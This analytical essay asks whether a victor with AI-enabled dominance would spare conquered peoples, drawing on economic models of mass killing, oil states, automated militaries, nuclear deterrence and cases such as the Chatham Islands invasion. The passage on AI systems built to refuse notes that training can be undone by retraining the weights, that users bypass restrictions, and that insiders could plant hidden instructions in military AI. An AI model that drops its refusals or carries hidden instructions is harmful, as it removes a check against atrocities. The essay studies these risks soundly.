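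Killing also has costs. In the 2010 version, Esteban and colleagues note that including them would not change the general results, but they could be decisive when so little else is at stake. If upkeep is 0.01 per person, feeding 40 people indefinitely costs the equivalent of 3.6 today. A victor would save money by letting them live if a massacre cost more than that.

Withholding food, however, takes no effort or resources. People who depend on the victor for food are therefore in more danger than people who can feed themselves, even if the victor cares equally little about both. The Soviet prisoners in open-air camps depended on their captors for food, while the farmers of Lesbos could grow their own.

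A victor could also expel the defeated group. The 2010 version treats killing and forced displacement as equivalent because either removes the group's claim on the revenue, though they are obviously not equivalent to the people concerned. A victor with some small regard for their lives might refuse to kill them but still drive them off land it wanted. In the formula, that victor would have a $v$ high enough to rule out killing them and a $c$ high enough to rule out leaving them where they are.

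When the victor is very rich, even weak values can determine whether it spares the defeated. Suppose its income is 10,000 and keeping the 40 people alive costs 0.8 a year. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of its income, so it would spare them even if it cared about them very little. But if it had even a slight wish to see them dead, $v$ would be negative, and it would kill them even if their upkeep cost nothing. No model of self-interest can show whether real people's values are strong enough to outweigh the cost of upkeep, or whether those values favor mercy.

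### How well the data fit

Esteban and colleagues compared wars fought between 1960 and 2000, defining a mass killing as the deliberate massacre of at least 50,000 civilians. They found mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars, about a third, and in none of the 23 wars between states. Their explanation is that two groups in one country, unlike two separate states, will go on sharing a budget after the war, so the winner gains by reducing the number of claimants.

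That difference is much too large to be luck, but it has other possible causes. Many wars between states end before either side controls the other's population, so the winner never gets the opportunity. If the explanation is right, though, annexation brings a defeated country some risk, because it gives the country some claim on the victor's revenue that it would not have if it kept its own government.

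In their 2015 study, Esteban and colleagues tested the model on countries around the world from 1960 to 2007 and on individual ethnic groups. They reported that the results confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds, with a higher risk of mass killing in countries that had more of these resources. Countries with higher income per person, a rough proxy for labor productivity, had a lower risk. An ongoing civil war and a mass killing the year before also predicted further killing, while democracy made no reliable difference.

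The results for ethnic groups fit less neatly. Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, reports that groups were at greater risk where there was oil or diamonds, and also where the soil was good. Good soil makes farm labor more productive, which should protect people if rulers want to tax them, but it also makes the land more attractive to others. The land's appeal seems to have outweighed the protection, which suggests that the value of land, part of $c$ in the formula above, deserves as much attention as the value of labor.

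Hoeffler surveyed the wider research and found mixed evidence. One study found some sign that resource income raises the risk of genocide, and another found no significant link. Several studies found less killing in richer countries, but Rudolph Rummel, who studied governments from 1900 to 1987, found that income per person made no significant difference. Economists disagree even about whether higher income should make killing more or less likely. A richer society loses more from killing its people, but it also has better technology for doing it.

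Nearly all of these studies measure correlations, and mass killing itself makes a country poorer, so some of the poverty they link to mass killing may be its result. Anderton and Brauer (2019), in *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, cite an estimate that Rwanda's output fell by 58% in 1994, the year of its genocide, and took 17 years to return to the level it would have reached without the genocide.

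Research on rebel armies gives better support for the general idea. Jeremy Weinstein, whose work Hoeffler discusses, argues that rebels with money from foreign sponsors or natural resources are more violent toward civilians than rebels who need local support. We would expect this if being needed protects people. But part of his explanation is that rebellions able to offer loot attract recruits with weaker convictions, who may be more brutal for that reason. Outside money may therefore lower $v$ as well as make the population less useful.

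These findings are also hard to apply to a victor with AI-enabled dominance. About 93% of the mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 happened during wars within states, so the rulers in the data usually faced armed opponents. They also ruled people whose labor had some value. We can learn something from the data about moving from a high $\beta$ to a lower one, or from a weak rebellion to a strong one. But the data include few governments, if any, for which both the value of labor and the risk of revolt had fallen to zero, so the result for that case rests on the algebra.

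### Costs and motives outside the model

Esteban and colleagues assume that output per person stays the same after a massacre, which probably understates the killers' losses. Anderton and Brauer describe a comparison of many countries in which genocide since the Holocaust reduced output per worker by about 10%, with no recovery after ten years. Such losses fall on the survivors, including many in the ruling group, but they don't always deter rulers. In the tax example above, killing the losers cuts the country's total income from 130 to 90, yet the winners' income, including their after-tax earnings, rises from 88 to 90. Anderton and Brauer also mention Indonesia after 1966, where the group responsible for the killing seems to have prospered.

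The model also treats the ruling group as one person. Hoeffler reports an estimate that about 10% of the perpetrators in Rwanda caused 83% of the deaths. Another study surveyed a community in the northwest before the genocide and traced the survivors afterward. About 5% of the people there had been killed, although the survey had identified only one person as Tutsi. Many of the dead were Hutu who had owned more land than their neighbors or were known as troublemakers. Their killers had personal grudges and land to gain, whatever the government was trying to achieve.

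When there are only two groups, no third group is watching and fearing it will be next. A victor that ruled several defeated peoples would have to consider how the others would react if it murdered one. They might submit out of fear, as Cleon expected of Athens's allies, or fight because they thought they had nothing to lose, as Diodotus warned rebels would. If none of them could resist, their reaction would not matter to a self-interested victor, so adding more groups would change little.

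Scholars have studied the strategic side of genocide since at least 1979, when the sociologist Helen Fein wrote that genocide might appear to the perpetrator to be a rational choice. According to Anderton and Brauer, this approach is now well established, but many researchers think it needs to be combined with work on motives other than gain. The formula can account for some of these motives through $v$, which hatred lowers and pity raises.

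The formula fails for a victor who wants the defeated to stay alive and suffer. A victor who believed the defeated deserved years of punishment might use considerable resources to keep them alive. That victor's $v$ would be greater than $c$, so the formula would count this as sparing them.

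## Whether AI would remove each constraint

According to premise 3, a victor with AI-enabled dominance would no longer need labor, depend on its own agents, have to consider outsiders or fear a reversal. None of these four predictions had come true for any government by late 2026, and AI could make some of them true long before the others.

### Labor and the comparison with oil states

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence explains much of what governments do for citizens. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the tax revenue, and governments would have less reason to keep their people healthy, educated and content. Their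 argument concerns a state's own citizens, but Yelü Chucai reportedly gave Ögedei the same reason for sparing the Chinese.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series that compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil or minerals often neglect their people, because their revenue doesn't depend on having an educated population. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse in this respect, since oil eventually runs out and requires workers to pump it.

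One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. Almost three-quarters of its population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because untapped minerals produce no income and Congo has also had decades of war.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison. Both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who drew the comparison, think some oil-rich rulers built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

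In Oman, the threat was a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. From 1970 Sultan Qaboos offered the rebels an amnesty, took many of them into his own militias and spent oil money on the region. His government needed little from the people of Dhofar, and some of them were fighting it. In the model of Esteban and colleagues, a ruler in that position gains most by killing, but Qaboos paid them instead. Perhaps the government could easily afford the payments because its oil income was growing quickly, and a massacre might have driven more people to the rebels.

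Drago and Laine reply that a regime can always take such benefits back, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolt hopeless. Oman is some evidence against the first reply, since its public services kept growing long after the rebellion ended in 1975. The second reply is more serious, because if Qaboos was generous only because he feared revolt, he would have had no reason to be generous once he was safe.

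Norway is the standard objection to the comparison with oil states. Its government has saved more than $1.7 trillion from oil, or over $300,000 per person, and Norwegians are among the best-off in the world. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

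Other critics doubt that there is a general pattern to explain. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil and minerals may have harmed democracy only in certain places, or only after the price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show what institutions can do.

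Most plausibly, income that doesn't come from people's work makes it easier for a government to neglect them but doesn't force it to. In the terms used for premise 2, the need for taxpayers contributes to good treatment, but good treatment doesn't always depend on it.

This is less reassuring for a defeated enemy than for Norwegians, who can vote. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates support their citizens lavishly, but the foreign workers who make up most of their residents get very little of the money. *The benevolence of the butcher* traces decent treatment to mutual need. One reader of the essay doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labor earns 60% of national income rather than 0%, and pointed out that voters would keep their formal power over the government even if their work were worthless. That may well be true, but formal power protects the defeated only if the victor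 gives them some.

### Useful work that still doesn't pay

People could still find work alongside machines that did everything better, because it makes sense to leave some jobs to people as long as there are too few machines to do them all. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is a good reason to doubt that human labor will ever be worth exactly nothing.

But a self-interested victor would also consider the resources that the defeated use. Suppose a farmer produces $5 a day on land where machines could produce $20 after covering their own cost. The farmer's work is useful, but the victor would still gain $15 a day by taking the land. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and AI systems to compete in this way for land, energy and raw materials. So the labor of the defeated could stop protecting them well before it became worthless.

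AI may also replace some kinds of work earlier than others. Drago and Laine think people might keep doing manual jobs for a while after AI takes over office jobs, until robots improve. This order would be bad for a conquered population, because the need for physical work has mostly protected people's lives, while the need for willing cooperation has sometimes protected their freedom too. If AI could run a conquered country's tax offices but not dig its mines, the victor would no longer need to win over the officials but would still need the miners, and the obvious danger would be forced labor.

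AI could do a lot of office work by late 2026, but no government was close to managing without human workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of American national income had stayed at about 60% for over a century. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies provided as large a share as oil does in those two countries, the comparison with oil states would be much stronger.

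National averages can be misleading here, though, because a victor doesn't have to automate its whole economy to do without the people of one province. California's settlers could do without Native workers once enough other people had arrived, and a modest number of machines might replace the workers of a small conquered territory.

### Armies and bureaucracies without people

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon them. A dictator whose police, army and civil service consisted of AI systems that followed his orders would no longer depend on people who could abandon him.

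Machines that always obeyed would reduce the fraction who refuse, $r$, to zero in the earlier condition for carrying out a massacre, and a factory could increase the number available, $N$, as far as its materials allowed. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth. Nobody has built such a weapon, but it would let a few people carry out a massacre that once required an army.

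Citizens have more to lose from an automated army than a defeated enemy does, because they had more protection to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human forces restrain a government. It can't do too much harm to the population it recruits from, and its soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. The first restraint protects the victor's own people but does little for foreigners, and rulers have often avoided it at home by sending in troops from elsewhere. The second could protect anyone, but soldiers and police have a poor record of refusing orders to harm outsiders.

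The ruler of an automated state would also depend on a new group of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders could plant hidden instructions in a military AI system, or that foreign hackers could take it over. A general who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade thousands of people, any of whom might report him, but someone who controlled the software might not have to persuade anyone. A ruler worried about this might keep some human soldiers, or divide control of the machines among several people, who could then object to an order. But they would be far fewer than the soldiers in an army, and the ruler could choose them for their loyalty.

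People who write laws limiting the use of force often assume that human soldiers will do the fighting. A 2014 US bill would have required the president to consult Congress about any "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons that lasted a day and involved no soldiers might not count.

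In Ukraine, drones do much of the killing, but both armies still need infantry to hold ground and people to build, launch and repair the drones. As of late 2026, no government had a force that could occupy a country without human soldiers.

### AI systems built to refuse

AI systems don't have to be built to obey every order. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could build AI systems that respect other countries' sovereignty and would refuse to help destroy those countries. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow them. A specification could include a rule about sovereignty.

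If this worked, it could restrain a victor more effectively than human conscience has. The men who refused in Reserve Police Battalion 101 were too few to prevent the massacre. Copies of one AI system are much more alike than five hundred policemen, so if one copy refused an order, the others would probably refuse it too. That would put $r$ close to 1, but $r$ would be close to 0 if the system accepted the order. The outcome would therefore depend on how its developers had trained it.

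Patell and Guest admit that this training is unreliable. Users have repeatedly gotten AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent. Anyone with a copy of a system's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also undo much of the training cheaply. A victor that owned its AI systems could therefore retrain them to obey, which no commander could have done to the men who stepped out of line at Józefów.

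The system could also help the victor without taking part in the attack. It might refuse to design a weapon but assist with ordinary research that led to one, or help to build a more obedient successor. A rule against all such help would prohibit much useful science. To stop the victor from removing the rule, the system's designers would have to make it permanent, but many researchers consider it essential that people can correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Patell and Guest add that a method for making good principles permanent would work equally well for bad ones.

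An AI's refusal to take part in a massacre may still delay a victor who can remove that refusal. A day's delay was enough for the Athenians to change their minds about Mytilene. Patell and Guest suggest that the government could require a public process for changing a model specification, audit any removal of its guarantees, and limit access to systems that lack them. These rules would give opponents of a massacre time to object. They would not help if nobody with influence wanted to object, or if the victor ignored its own procedures.

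### Outgrowing the opinion of others

Patell and Guest focus mainly on a different audience, foreign governments that might fear American dominance. A government that expected the United States to destroy its country once American power allowed it might start a war to prevent this. The United States would therefore benefit from convincing its rivals that it would leave them alone.

Governments usually keep their promises partly because they will need other governments again. A state with AI-enabled dominance might not need them, because it could, as Patell and Guest put it, "outgrow the international system entirely". It would then be able to do without foreign trade and alliances, and other countries would have no means of punishing it.

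They call one part of the difficulty the power shift problem. How a country behaves while others can resist it may be weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't, and a penalty that matters to it now may not matter later. In the earlier model, a government that stood to lose $10 billion in aid had a strong reason to avoid a massacre. If its economy grew a hundredfold, losing $10 billion would matter to it about as much as losing $100 million does today.

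The type shift problem is that the country's intentions may also change. New leaders may replace the ones who made the promise, or the same leaders may want different things once they have nothing to fear. No government has ever held this much power, so rivals would have little evidence about how such power affects the people who hold it.

An expensive gesture of goodwill would not help. Let $W$ be the United States' losses from a preventive war, and let $D$ be what an aggressive American government would gain by using its dominance against its rivals. A restrained government would gain nothing from doing so. Suppose rivals will attack unless the United States makes a gesture that costs $K$. Patell and Guest call this a sunk cost because the money is gone whatever happens next.

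A restrained government will pay if

$$K < W,$$

because the gesture costs it less than a war would. An aggressive government will pay if

$$K < W + D,$$

because the gesture saves it from a war and also lets it wait until it is dominant. If a war would cost 10 and dominance is worth 100, the restrained government will pay up to 10 and the aggressive one up to 110. Any gesture that a restrained government is willing to make, an aggressive one will make too, so rivals can learn nothing from it.

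A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more useful. An aggressive government will keep the promise if the penalty is at least as large as $D$, or 100 in this example. Such a penalty might also reveal which governments are aggressive, but only in the special case where an aggressive government would rather fight immediately than become dominant and not use its power. Ordinary penalties, such as a damaged reputation, are probably much smaller than $D$, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy.

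Patell and Guest don't think reputation would become worthless. A dominant country might still prefer being admired as a source of prosperity to being hated as a tyrant, and it could satisfy that preference with very little sacrifice. But the preference would come from the country's own values, not from anything outsiders could do to it.

### Promises that a victor couldn't break

If no outsider could punish a dominant state, the state would have to arrange its own punishment in advance. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would keep or destroy it if the United States broke its promise. This might be AI chips. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them over a network, and the host could seize or destroy them after an American attack.

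They see three difficulties with this. First, if the United States got its property back on a fixed date, it could wait until the day after. Second, the amount in escrow would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from dominance, and powerful AI might make almost anything easy to replace, though they mention prized historical artifacts as a possible exception. Third, a country strong enough to destroy its rivals might be strong enough to take its property back by force, although it would have to strike the host at the same moment as its rivals, before the host could destroy anything.

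A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make the attack itself impossible or nearly impossible. The United States could build AI systems without certain dangerous abilities, or weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would then need to be sure the United States had no other AI systems in a secret data center, and that nobody could set off the weapons by faking an attack. Patell and Guest say the methods for checking such things are still at an early stage. They also think it very unlikely that the United States would currently agree to the more drastic of these measures, and doubt that it obviously should.

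They cautiously conclude that the United States would have great difficulty reassuring rivals who were certain that it would become dominant and would want to destroy them. But rivals are likely to be unsure about both, and might also expect to catch up soon, so modest measures could be enough to prevent a war.

That would help states that can still threaten a war. A promise to respect sovereignty does much less for a people that has already lost its sovereignty, and nothing for a minority like Syria's Alawites, who have no state of their own. These people also have nothing to bargain with, so they will benefit from these measures only if outsiders demand it on their behalf while the outsiders still have some leverage.

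Outsiders still had leverage in late 2026. The most advanced AI chips came mostly from factories in Taiwan that used Dutch machines, so no country could build the best AI systems alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping data centers and the important parts of the chip industry spread across several democratic countries. This would mainly prevent any one country from becoming too powerful, but it would also leave foreigners with something to withhold.

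### Whether any state could be safe from its rivals

A dominant state would have to make itself safe from other countries' nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that these weapons were central to preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side knew that if it attacked, the other would still have enough weapons left to destroy it.

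To remove this threat, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 200 is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Even if the chance of stopping each warhead is 99.9%, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets through. In reality the chances aren't independent, and a single undetected submarine could launch dozens of warheads.

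Patell and Guest themselves say it is not at all clear that AI-enabled dominance is possible. They cite work by Mitre and colleagues and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani on how much would have to go right. They also cite a forthcoming study by Coates, who concludes that a state is unlikely to become dominant just by being the only one with powerful AI. In an interview with Rodriguez (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two agree that a state whose AI defeated nuclear deterrence could become unrivaled in its ability to threaten and coerce others, but they think AI probably won't defeat it.

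Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He points out that military planners have long considered a first strike on an enemy's nuclear forces, which could start and finish a war within hours, and he thinks a large lead in AI could make one possible. An attacker with very good missile defenses would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground, because it could shoot down the surviving missiles after launch.

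The two sides may be imagining AI leads of different sizes. An AI system somewhat better than the rival's would not expose submarines hidden in the oceans, but decades' worth of new sensors and weapons might, if the rival had none of them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the lead would also have to open up suddenly. If AI improved military power only gradually, other countries could build their own systems and keep up.

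MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how a small lead might grow. If two countries double their capabilities once a year and one is a year ahead, the leader will always have twice as much as the other. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three, then a month and a half), the gap widens. If both countries start at 1, a year apart, then ten and a half months after the second one starts, the first has reached 16 and the second is still below 2. No country could keep this up for long, but a short period might be enough for the leader.

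The rivals could also anticipate this. Katzke and Futerman expect them to consider attacking data centers and chip factories while they still can, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A state may therefore become less safe for a time before it is safe from reversal.

By late 2026, no country had publicly shown that it could find all, or nearly all, of a major rival's nuclear submarines, so dominance over the whole world remained speculative. Dominance over a particular people would require less, because most defeated peoples have had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on their behalf. AI could make a population helpless long before it made the victor safe from every other state, much as Athens was able to destroy Melos while Sparta was still undefeated.

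### Sabotage by the defeated

People who can't win a battle can still cut cables, poison reservoirs and hide saboteurs. Skeptics of automated occupation argue that no number of robots could secure the mines and power stations of a country whose people were determined to destroy them. An automated economy may be easier to disrupt than an ordinary one, because so much of it would depend on a few data centers and the power lines that feed them. On this view, an occupier still needs most of the population to at least tolerate its rule.

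Better surveillance would weaken this argument. Kulveit and colleagues think advanced AI might let a government predict unrest and stop it before it began. Occupiers have usually failed against guerrillas because they couldn't tell guerrillas apart from everyone else, and AI could make them much easier to identify. It could also make killing less tempting, since a victor that can identify the twenty people planning an attack has less reason to punish their village.

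The threat of sabotage, like the fear of revolt, can lead a victor either to conciliate a population or to remove it. The sultan of Oman bought off his rebels, while the British put Boer families in camps. A victor that wanted only the mines and didn't need the miners could secure the mines by removing everyone who lived nearby. The ability to do damage therefore protects a hostile population only as long as the victor finds it easier to come to terms with the population than to remove it.

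### The order in which the constraints fall

AI would probably not remove all these constraints in the same year, so for a time a self-interested victor would face only some of them.

| What AI has removed | What still constrains the victor | What self-interest would favor |
|---|---|---|
| the danger of revolt | the need for labor | keeping people alive and at work, with few rights |
| the need for officials | the need for manual workers | forced labor |
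| the need for labor | the danger of revolt | killing, expelling or paying off the defeated |
| the need for human soldiers | the opinion of outsiders | harming people where outsiders can't see it |
| the danger from the defeated | the danger from rival states | avoiding harm that rivals would punish |

The third row is the dangerous combination identified earlier, in which people have nothing to offer the victor but can still threaten it. The defeated would be safer if AI secured the victor against revolt before it replaced their labor. Revolt would already be hopeless by the time their labor lost its value, so the victor would have no need to kill them in self-defense. They would still be alive at that point, though they might have spent years under harsh rule.

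There is some reason to expect this order. Governments can already use AI to watch people, and stopping a rebellion doesn't require robots that can farm and mine. The largest powers also have the most to spend on surveillance and weapons. But a victor can secure itself against a conquered province much more easily than against a nuclear rival that might support the province. It could stop needing the province's workers while still fearing what its rival might do there. Fear of this kind was one of the Soviet Union's reasons for shooting the Polish officers at Katyn.

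Removing one constraint can also weaken another. Some of what outsiders know about massacres comes from the accounts, diaries and videos of soldiers who took part. An automated force would have no such witnesses, so the chance that outsiders learned of a massacre, $s$ in the earlier formula, might fall. Satellites and AI tools for analyzing their images would raise it again, though the images wouldn't show who gave the order.

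If the defeated know that revolt will be hopeless in two years, they have a reason to revolt now, just as rival states have a reason to attack before it is too late. The victor knows this and may crack down early. A believable promise of decent treatment afterwards would remove much of the reason for either side to act early, but the power shift problem makes that promise hard to believe.

A quick transition would shorten the dangerous period, but that period could still be deadly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century's technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions would still think and decide at their usual speed. For example, about two million Soviet prisoners died in German hands in roughly eight months, before the German authorities had fully changed their minds about whether they needed them.

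## Powerful groups that faced little constraint

No victor has yet been free of all four constraints, but a few powerful groups have been free of two or three. Their behavior is better evidence about premise 4 than the occupations of 1945, when the victors had every reason for leniency. The table shows roughly how strong each constraint was in four cases.

| | Need for labor | Own side might refuse | Outsiders with leverage | Danger of reversal |
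|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori invaders of the Chatham Islands, from 1835 | strong | very weak | absent at first | very weak |
| United States and Native nations, after 1890 | weak | moderate, through reformers and voters | weak | absent |
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | absent | moderate | moderate, through allies | strong, though not from nuclear weapons |
| Britain and the Atlantic slave trade, 1807–1867 | strong in its colonies | strong, through voters | mostly opposed to Britain's policy | absent |

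Only the first two cases involve a defeated people. The Soviet Union was an undefeated rival, and Britain had not defeated the Africans it tried to keep out of slavery.

### The Chatham Islands

The Chatham Islands are nearly 800 kilometers from mainland New Zealand. Their people, the Moriori, share Polynesian ancestry with the mainland's Māori but had lived apart from them for centuries. About 1,600 or 1,700 Moriori lived there in 1835. They followed a law against killing that they traced to an early chief, Nunuku, who had laid a curse on anyone who broke it.

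The invaders came from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. Other Māori with muskets had driven them from Taranaki, their home on the North Island, and they no longer felt safe near Wellington, where they had settled. *Chatham Islands*, an entry in New Zealand's online encyclopedia Te Ara, quotes a visitor to the islands who reported that birds, eels and shellfish were plentiful and that the inhabitants had no weapons and did not know how to fight.

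About 900 people made the crossing in late 1835, in two trips on a trading ship. The first party arrived weak and sick, and the Moriori nursed them. When the newcomers turned hostile, a thousand Moriori men met to decide what to do. In the encyclopedia's entry on the Moriori, Davis and Solomon report that the younger men wanted to fight, since they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and they prevailed. Only their beliefs held the Moriori back, since no person could have punished them for fighting, and most of them died as a result.

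The invaders walked across the islands claiming land and killing people. Davis and Solomon put the number killed at around 300, while Te Ara's account of the islands puts it at over 200, or between a fifth and a sixth of the population. The invaders enslaved the survivors, who numbered 1,200 to 1,300 according to *Te Manutukutuku* (2001), the newsletter of the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the New Zealand government.

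In 1870 some of the invaders explained their actions to the Native Land Court. *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court* (Boast, 2010) quotes Rakataau of Ngāti Mutunga, who said they had caught all the people and killed some who ran away, but that "it was in accordance with our custom". On the mainland, a tribe gained a right to land by conquering and then occupying it. The killing established a claim, and it was hardly self-defense, since the invaders had chosen the islands partly because their inhabitants were peaceful.

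The need for labor can explain why the invaders enslaved most Moriori instead of killing them. The slaves grew potatoes and other vegetables, which their owners sold to whaling ships and later to the Australian goldfields. But owners who cared only about the harvest would have wanted their workers to be healthy and have children. The Tribunal describes accounts in which the owners forbade Moriori to marry or have children, and Verdon, who covered its findings for the *New Zealand Herald*, reports that for a time the owners killed them on a whim. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, from violence, introduced diseases and despair, and only 101 Moriori were left in 1862.

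The invaders had recently lost their own homes to a stronger enemy, so they knew from experience that fortunes could reverse, but this doesn't seem to have made them more merciful.

Outsiders who could have helped the Moriori came to the islands for other reasons. In 1839 a French warship burned Māori villages and canoes to avenge the crew of a French whaler. Britain took over New Zealand in 1840 but maintained that the Chathams were not part of the new colony (Phillipson, 1994, *Preliminary Report to the Waitangi Tribunal*). It added them in 1842. The local magistrate did not proclaim the slaves free until 1863, although Moriori elders had been petitioning the governor since the 1850s. The Tribunal found that the government could have intervened sooner, and that many people died because it did not. Officials knew about the slavery for years, so the low term in the earlier formula was $a$,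 their willingness to act.

Christianity may have helped before the government did. Missionaries came to live on the islands in 1842. A Moriori leader, Ngamunangapaoa Karaka, told the Land Court that his people remained in bondage until they heard the gospel, and that even afterwards their masters kept wood and water from them. According to the judge's summary of the evidence, he and other Moriori witnesses said the invaders became less severe only after Christianity arrived. New beliefs are a plausible reason, because the owners still wanted the labor. But self-interest could also explain the change, because the number of slaves was falling, which made each one more valuable, and missionaries could tell the outside world what they saw.

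The surviving Moriori were free by 1863, but they did not get their land back. In 1870 the Land Court gave more than 97% of it to Ngāti Mutunga, who had conquered the islands and still held them in 1840, the year the court used to decide such claims. Most of the conquerors had gone home to Taranaki by 1870, and Solomon (2019), in *Moriori still setting the record straight*, notes that Moriori outnumbered Māori on the islands. The judge set aside a few reserves for the Moriori, the largest of 2,000 acres, and dismissed their claim to Pitt Island.

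Boast, who gave evidence for Ngāti Mutunga in the Tribunal's inquiry, accepts that the decision looks like a great injustice. He says the tribe refused to share partly because the colonial government had confiscated its land in Taranaki. In 2020 the New Zealand government apologized to the Moriori, returned some land and paid them NZ$18 million.

The first years after the invasion went much as premise 4 would predict. The invaders had no one to fear or impress, and they spared people mainly to use them. But their customs also mattered, because under them killing was a proper way to take possession of land. Invaders with the same muskets and appetite for potatoes, but with something like Nunuku's law, would probably have behaved very differently.

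### Native nations after 1890

On 29 December 1890 American soldiers killed at least 250 Lakota, many of them women and children, at Wounded Knee in South Dakota. By then, large-scale armed resistance by Native nations was over. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native people in a country of 76 million. Some worked for ranchers and farmers, but the American economy could easily have done without their labor, and they had no prospect of reversing their defeat.

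Settlers still wanted Native land. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the president divide reservations into individual farms, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and let the government sell the "surplus" to outsiders. The government was supposed to hold each farm in trust for 25 years, but a 1906 law let officials end the trust early, and many families then lost their farms to taxes, debt or fraud. Native land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The courts offered little protection. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override its treaties with Native nations without their consent.

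The government did not kill the people whose land it took. It gave many of them rations, though often not enough, and paid for boarding schools. Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the best-known school, at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, said his aim was to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man." Teachers punished children for speaking their own languages, and an 1893 law let officials withhold rations from parents who kept their children at home. In 2024 a federal investigation confirmed that at least 973 children had died at such schools since 1819, and the real number is probably higher.

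A purely self-interested government would not have paid for any of this. Many of the people who promoted allotment and boarding schools called themselves "friends of the Indian", and they believed that Native people would die out unless they became Christian farmers. In the earlier formula, they put a positive value, $v$, on Native lives, and for a rich country even a small $v$ was enough to justify paying for rations, which helped keep people alive. But they saw little worth keeping in Native religions, languages or governments, and they used the same values to justify taking Native children from their families.

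Policy became milder in the following decades, although Native nations had become no more dangerous. About 10,000 Native men served in the First World War, and in 1924 Congress gave citizenship to the roughly 125,000 Native people who lacked it. Some Native nations objected because they considered themselves separate countries. Arizona and New Mexico kept many Native people from voting until 1948.

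Organized pressure at home did more to change policy. In 1922 a bill in Congress threatened to give settlers land claimed by the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico. The Pueblos campaigned against it with the help of a national federation of women's clubs and a former social worker, John Collier, and the bill failed. In 1928 a team of private researchers published the Meriam Report, which described widespread disease and poverty on reservations. It also found that boarding schools spent about eleven cents a day on each child's food.

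Collier became commissioner of Indian affairs in 1933. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment, helped Native nations set up recognized governments, and authorized up to $2 million a year to buy land for them. Collier's officials could still be high-handed. They made Navajo families give up many sheep to prevent soil erosion, and Navajo voters narrowly rejected the act.

In 1946 Congress created the Indian Claims Commission to hear claims over land that the government had taken unfairly. The commission paid money but did not return any land, and it usually based payment on the land's value when it was taken, without interest. It had awarded about $818 million by the time it closed in 1978.

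Foreign opinion explains little of this improvement. Citizenship and the 1934 act both came before the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for the world's approval. The Claims Commission fits this explanation better, because President Truman mentioned opinion abroad when he signed the law. But many of the commission's supporters in Congress wanted to pay off old claims so that the government could end its obligations to Native nations. Congress openly adopted that goal in 1953, when Soviet propaganda was making heavy use of American racism, and the government then withdrew recognition from more than a hundred tribes and bands.

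A better self-interested explanation is that settlers already had most of the land they wanted. Farm prices had also collapsed by 1934, so the country lost little by leaving the rest alone. That probably made it easier to end allotment, but it doesn't explain why Congress agreed to buy land back. The most likely explanation is that the Pueblos and other Native campaigners, together with reformers who had changed their minds about what Native people needed, found allies in a government that had to answer to voters.

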